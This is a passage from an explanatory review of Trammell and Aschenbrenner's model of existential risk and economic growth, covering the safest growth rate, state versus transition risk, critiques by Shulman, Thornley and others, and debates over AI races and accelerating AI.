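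In the 2024 formula, a complete and permanent stop is the safest course whenever ζ is above zero, because society never faces the risks of later levels. But slowing down without stopping can be more dangerous than carrying on at the same speed. If ζ is 0.5, for example, cutting the speed to a quarter doubles the total risk society faces on the way to any given level.

A planner who responds to danger loosens the condition. When development speeds up, the hazard rate rises, and the planner gives up more consumption for safety. Once the planner has begun to make such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

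ζ < 1 + b / (γ − 1)

where b measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers the hazard rate. With b at 2 and γ at 1.5, as in the 2024 example, the limit is 5 instead of 1. Before the planner begins, the limit is still 1. In that example the planner gives up nothing until about 2049, so the looser condition wouldn't yet apply today.

The looser condition also depends on being able to protect against several dangers at once. Suppose that halving the risk from an experiment means halving consumption while it runs. Running two experiments at the same time then requires one period of sacrifice instead of two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which guards against every laboratory at once. The assumption is wrong for protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. They admit that their formula exaggerates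 the benefit and say that in other plausible models policy probably wouldn't make acceleration safer.

### The safest growth rate

In the 2024 formula for transition risk, the hazard rate drops to zero when development stops. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise a growing literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. They write, in a passage that 2PM quotes, that stagnation is safe only if existing technology poses no existential risk. If there is any state risk, the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk is above zero. This replaces the 2024 result that a full stop is safest under transition risk, which now holds only where stopping would leave no existential risk.

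A simple calculation shows how the two sorts of risk pull against each other. Suppose that at today's speed, state risk will contribute 0.3 to cumulative risk and transition risk 0.1, and that ζ is 2. If society moves m times as fast at every level of technology and doesn't change its safety policy, the total becomes

0.3/m + 0.1·m

Cumulative risk is lowest when m is about 1.7, where it falls from 0.4 to about 0.35 and the chance of survival rises from 67% to 71%. Growth faster than that would raise it again. If ζ were 1 or less, faster growth would always be safer, which is one way the safest growth rate can be very high.

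The same calculation shows that the safest growth rate can be above zero but below today's, in which case people who want to slow down are right. If state risk contributed 0.1 and transition risk 0.3, the safest speed would be about 0.58 times today's, so an economy growing at 2% a year should slow to just under 1.2%. If they contributed 0.01 and 0.39, the safest speed would be about a sixth of today's.

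The answer therefore depends on how much of the danger is state risk. If Trammell's illustrative 4:1 split between state risk and transition risk held at every level of technology, and ζ were 2, doubling the speed would be safest. But his figures describe the present hazard rate. If most of the danger comes from technologies that nobody has invented yet, as Ord's estimate for this century suggests, transition risk could be a much larger share of the total, and the safest speed would be lower.

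## Whether real societies would buy enough safety

In Aschenbrenner's models, a single planner sets safety policy for the whole world. The planner may care little about the distant future, but knows how dangerous each technology is, considers the danger to everybody, and can make everybody comply. In reality, about 200 governments set safety policy, and the firms and laboratories they regulate compete with one another. If they all respond to growing wealth roughly as the planner does, faster growth still brings safety forward, but if they don't, it may bring forward only the dangerous technology.

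### Rivals instead of a planner

Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, objected that Aschenbrenner was assuming away "approximately all of the problem", in a comment that another user quoted under Aschenbrenner's forum post. He argued that a planner deciding for the whole world would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. The planner would also have learned enough from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, to stop Covid-19.

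Shulman blames this partly on a mismatch between who pays for safety and who benefits. Even the largest country is a small fraction of the world, politicians focus on their terms of office, and a single voter has almost no stake in the result. Governments also create danger deliberately, because they fear what a rival will do if they hold back. A rich country that fears conquest has as much reason to arm itself as a poor one, and it has more money to spend on weapons.

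Trammell agreed that the world spends too little on safety, but he thought neglect of future generations explained more of the shortfall than rivalry between countries did. He guessed that the United States would pay perhaps ten times as much for a given reduction in risk if it cared about the rest of the world as much as itself, and many orders of magnitude more if it gave future welfare full weight.

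Shulman replied that concern for the far future can make a race worse, because it makes control of that future a bigger prize. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists wanted a preventive war, partly because they feared lasting totalitarianism. He added that a rational regulator for the whole world would hold back a technology with even a 1% chance of destroying society, even if it had no special concern for distant generations. If he is right, what's missing is agreement among people alive today, which Trammell's figures for what one country would pay don't measure.

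### Too little safety, or safety that stops growing

Aschenbrenner already acknowledges this problem in the 2019 draft, where he calls protection from existential catastrophe a global public good and doubts that real societies provide the best amount of it. He warns against reading his curve as a prediction for any particular country. He still models a planner who chooses the best allocation, because nobody can foresee the institutions of coming centuries. Those institutions will probably aim for the best allocation, so he treats it as a "rough proxy" for what they will do.

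Aschenbrenner also treats the planner's choices as an upper limit, the "democratic possibilities frontier". Even perfectly designed institutions can't provide more safety than an impatient public wants. This is a sensible use of the model, but it makes the survival probabilities of 19.3% and 65% best cases for their parameters.

If governments undervalued safety by a constant factor, survival would be much less likely, but the argument would still hold. Suppose governments in the 2024 example give civilisation's survival only a tenth of the weight the planner does, because each ignores most of the people it protects. By a rough calculation, they start to give up consumption for safety around 2130 instead of 2049. By then the hazard rate has reached about 0.9% a year, five times its peak under the planner. The chance of survival from today is about 10% instead of 65%. But the hazard rate falls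 afterwards, because these governments also want more safety as their citizens get richer, so faster growth would still improve the odds.

The argument fails if growing wealth stops making society safer. In the 2024 formula, society has to give up an ever larger share of what it could consume for safety. If voters refused to give up more than half, the hazard rate would stop falling within about sixty years of the first sacrifices. It would then rise by 2% a year along with technology, and catastrophe would be certain. An arms race could have the same effect if military spending added danger faster than safety spending removed it.

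Trammell and Aschenbrenner accepted a version of this in 2024. They wrote that slowing technology can lower cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. They called for research on how policy goes wrong but didn't estimate how badly.

### How much safety goes unbought

In 2024 work that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments do far too little about catastrophic risk, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. They estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%.

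In the 2024 example, the world consumes about $72.5 trillion a year. If a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, a year of everybody's life is worth $290 trillion. Discounted at 2%, all future years together are worth about $14,500 trillion. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $14.5 trillion, or 36 times its cost.

A country with a quarter of the world's consumption would receive about $3.6 trillion of that benefit, so it should be willing to pay the whole bill. A country with 2% would receive $0.29 trillion and should let others pay. Free-riding can therefore explain why small countries don't pay for such a programme, but not why the largest ones don't. Either the largest countries' governments are failing their citizens or the estimate is too optimistic. The 1.85% comes from Toby Ord's educated guesses, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely only on the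 proportion by which the spending would reduce it.

Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or 1/400 of the programme's yearly cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is probably far too low as a measure of safety as they define it. It leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation, and much of the work that also prevents smaller disasters.

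They also use Shulman and Thornley's estimate to calculate b, the exponent that measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers the hazard rate. They get at least 87 at today's level of spending, compared with 2 in their example. If the exponent stayed that high, giving up 1% of consumption would cut the hazard rate by more than half. This makes Thorstad's doubt about whether people can buy safety less pressing, at least for the first purchases. But it also makes the planner look less realistic, because the world still hasn't bought safety that would be extremely cheap.

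Shulman and Thornley argue that governments could reduce existential risk almost as much by following cost-benefit analysis as by adopting a policy devoted to the far future. Like Aschenbrenner, they think a public with ordinary concerns would support extensive safety measures. But they want governments to make better decisions at today's level of wealth.

### Safety on a fixed timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth makes extinction certain. Safety improves with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

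δ = A · s, with s = (1 + t)^(−2)

A is the level of technology, and s is the danger that remains per unit of technology at time t. If A = (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5), cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. If instead A = (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5), which still approaches zero, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

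At time 3, for instance, s is 1/16 on both paths. Technology has reached 2 on the slow path and 8 on the fast one, so the hazard rate is 0.125 on the slow path and 0.5 on the fast one. On the fast path, society still spends less time at each level of technology, but it reaches each level with less protection. Even making technology on the slow path 10% more advanced at every date would raise cumulative risk to 2.2 and lower the chance of survival to 11%.

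The result would reverse if every doubling of technology, A, also cut s by more than half, because a faster path would then be safer at every date. Growth plausibly speeds up the development of vaccines and disease detection, which are themselves technologies. It probably does less for treaties, inspections and trust between rival governments, because these take years of negotiation even when the countries are rich.

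One argument about AI has the same structure. In questions under Aschenbrenner's forum post, riceissa attributes it to the computer engineer Wei Dai. On this view, safe artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is harder to build than an unsafe version and gets less effort, so slower growth would give safety work more time to catch up. riceissa adds a related argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from extra computing power. If so, a richer world with more chips would speed up A more than it improved s.

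The commenter Alex HT replied that safety depends on the resources people put into it, not on the time available. A poor and reckless society might waste the extra years. That is a fair reply to the claim that delay is enough, but a rich and reckless society could waste its money too. Alex HT also conceded that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of faster growth may never come. In the 2019 simulation, the hazard rate doesn't begin to fall for centuries.

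### Reviews of the model

Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts examined the 2020 version in a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, and *Book Review* draws heavily on Snodin's post. Neither reviewer had a background in economics. Trammell advised them, so their review was well informed but not independent. They still thought the paper should change people's views only a little.

"Existential Risk and Growth" treats several common objections to its model as weak. It says that adding machines and buildings, or replacing the model's immortal people with successive generations, would probably leave the important results unchanged. It also doesn't consider it absurd that almost everyone might eventually work in safety, since a world full of wonderful but dangerous goods could need that many people to watch over them. It takes the objection to the model's planner more seriously, and suggests reading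 the results as a best case for coordination.

The strongest objections concern the hazard formula. Its exponents are fixed, but the real effects of consumption and safety work could change as technologies mature. If safety technology is weak today and becomes powerful later, someone who measured the exponents now might wrongly conclude that catastrophe was certain. The formula also leaves out the possibility that society might switch to safer goods instead of consuming less.

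They considered a few modest conclusions robust: richer people would want to spend more on survival, and one can predict a time of perils without many special assumptions about future inventions. They were less confident about the choice between growth and patience. They thought persuading people to care more about the future was probably the easier way to reduce risk, but that this conclusion might depend on contentious assumptions in the model.

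A commenter under *Book Review* rejected the idea that safety can be produced like a commodity, because one group's caution can't offset another's recklessness. This matters most when a single mistake could cause a catastrophe. If 100 laboratories could each cause one, and each independently had a 99% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all of them would avoid it is about 37%. Growth might pay for better precautions in each laboratory, but it would probably also increase the number of laboratories.

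The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research, has also formally evaluated the paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Manheim, Bournakis and colleagues, 2024) brings together assessments by Seth Benzell and Ioannis Bournakis, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell published a response.

### What happens in a race

Trammell and Aschenbrenner kept the planner in their December 2025 version. Currie's draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) tests the idea more directly by dropping the planner. In the first of its two models, racing makes the competitors richer, and they eventually stop racing once they are rich enough. Aschenbrenner's mechanism can therefore work among rivals, but the outcome is still often inefficient, meaning the competitors could do better by coordinating.

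The second model describes a race to build powerful AI, in which teams may invest less in safety than a planner would. Trust between the teams and a large lead for one of them both improve the outcome. A team far enough ahead can adopt the planner's level of safety and still win. General economic growth doesn't necessarily create either condition, since it can enrich the leader and its rivals alike.

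### The argument for faster AI

In early 2025, James Pethokoukis used the paper in his newsletter Faster, please! to argue that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". He reasons that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger. This holds for state risk, which builds up over time, but not for Jones's models, where each step carries a fixed risk. Pethokoukis's quotation from the paper ends with a sentence about managing risks "rather than trying to slow down progress", but that sentence isn't in the corresponding passage of the December 2024 version.

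Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that bringing risky technologies forward without the ones that reduce risk doesn't necessarily make humanity safer. Speeding up AI alone could bring risky technologies forward in this way, unless AI also sped up the protective ones.

They also say that their result is no argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. Growth lowers risk in their model largely because "it hastens the day when regulation is severe". They cite the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which a reader might take to mean that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and write that their paper does not support that view.

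The regulation in their example is severe. A century after the planner first gives up consumption, society forgoes roughly 70% of what it could consume. People still consume about twice as much as they did when the sacrifices began, because technology has advanced so much. Pethokoukis remarks that rich countries sometimes invest too much in safety measures and regulations, but the model's case for faster growth depends on these sacrifices of consumption continuing to increase.

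The planner in Aschenbrenner's model faces no rivals. In his 2024 essay on AI, "Situational Awareness", however, Aschenbrenner warns that international competition to build superintelligence creates extreme risks, according to Pethokoukis's summary. His proposals include tighter security at AI laboratories, a partnership between government and industry, and an international regime to stop the technology from spreading.

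In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy draws a more cautious lesson from Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models. He argues that if societies increasingly prioritize safety over growth as they get richer, we should take seriously the claim that safety deserves more consideration than faster growth, all else being equal. He adds that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even a few years of safety technology advancing ahead of dangerous technology could be quite valuable.
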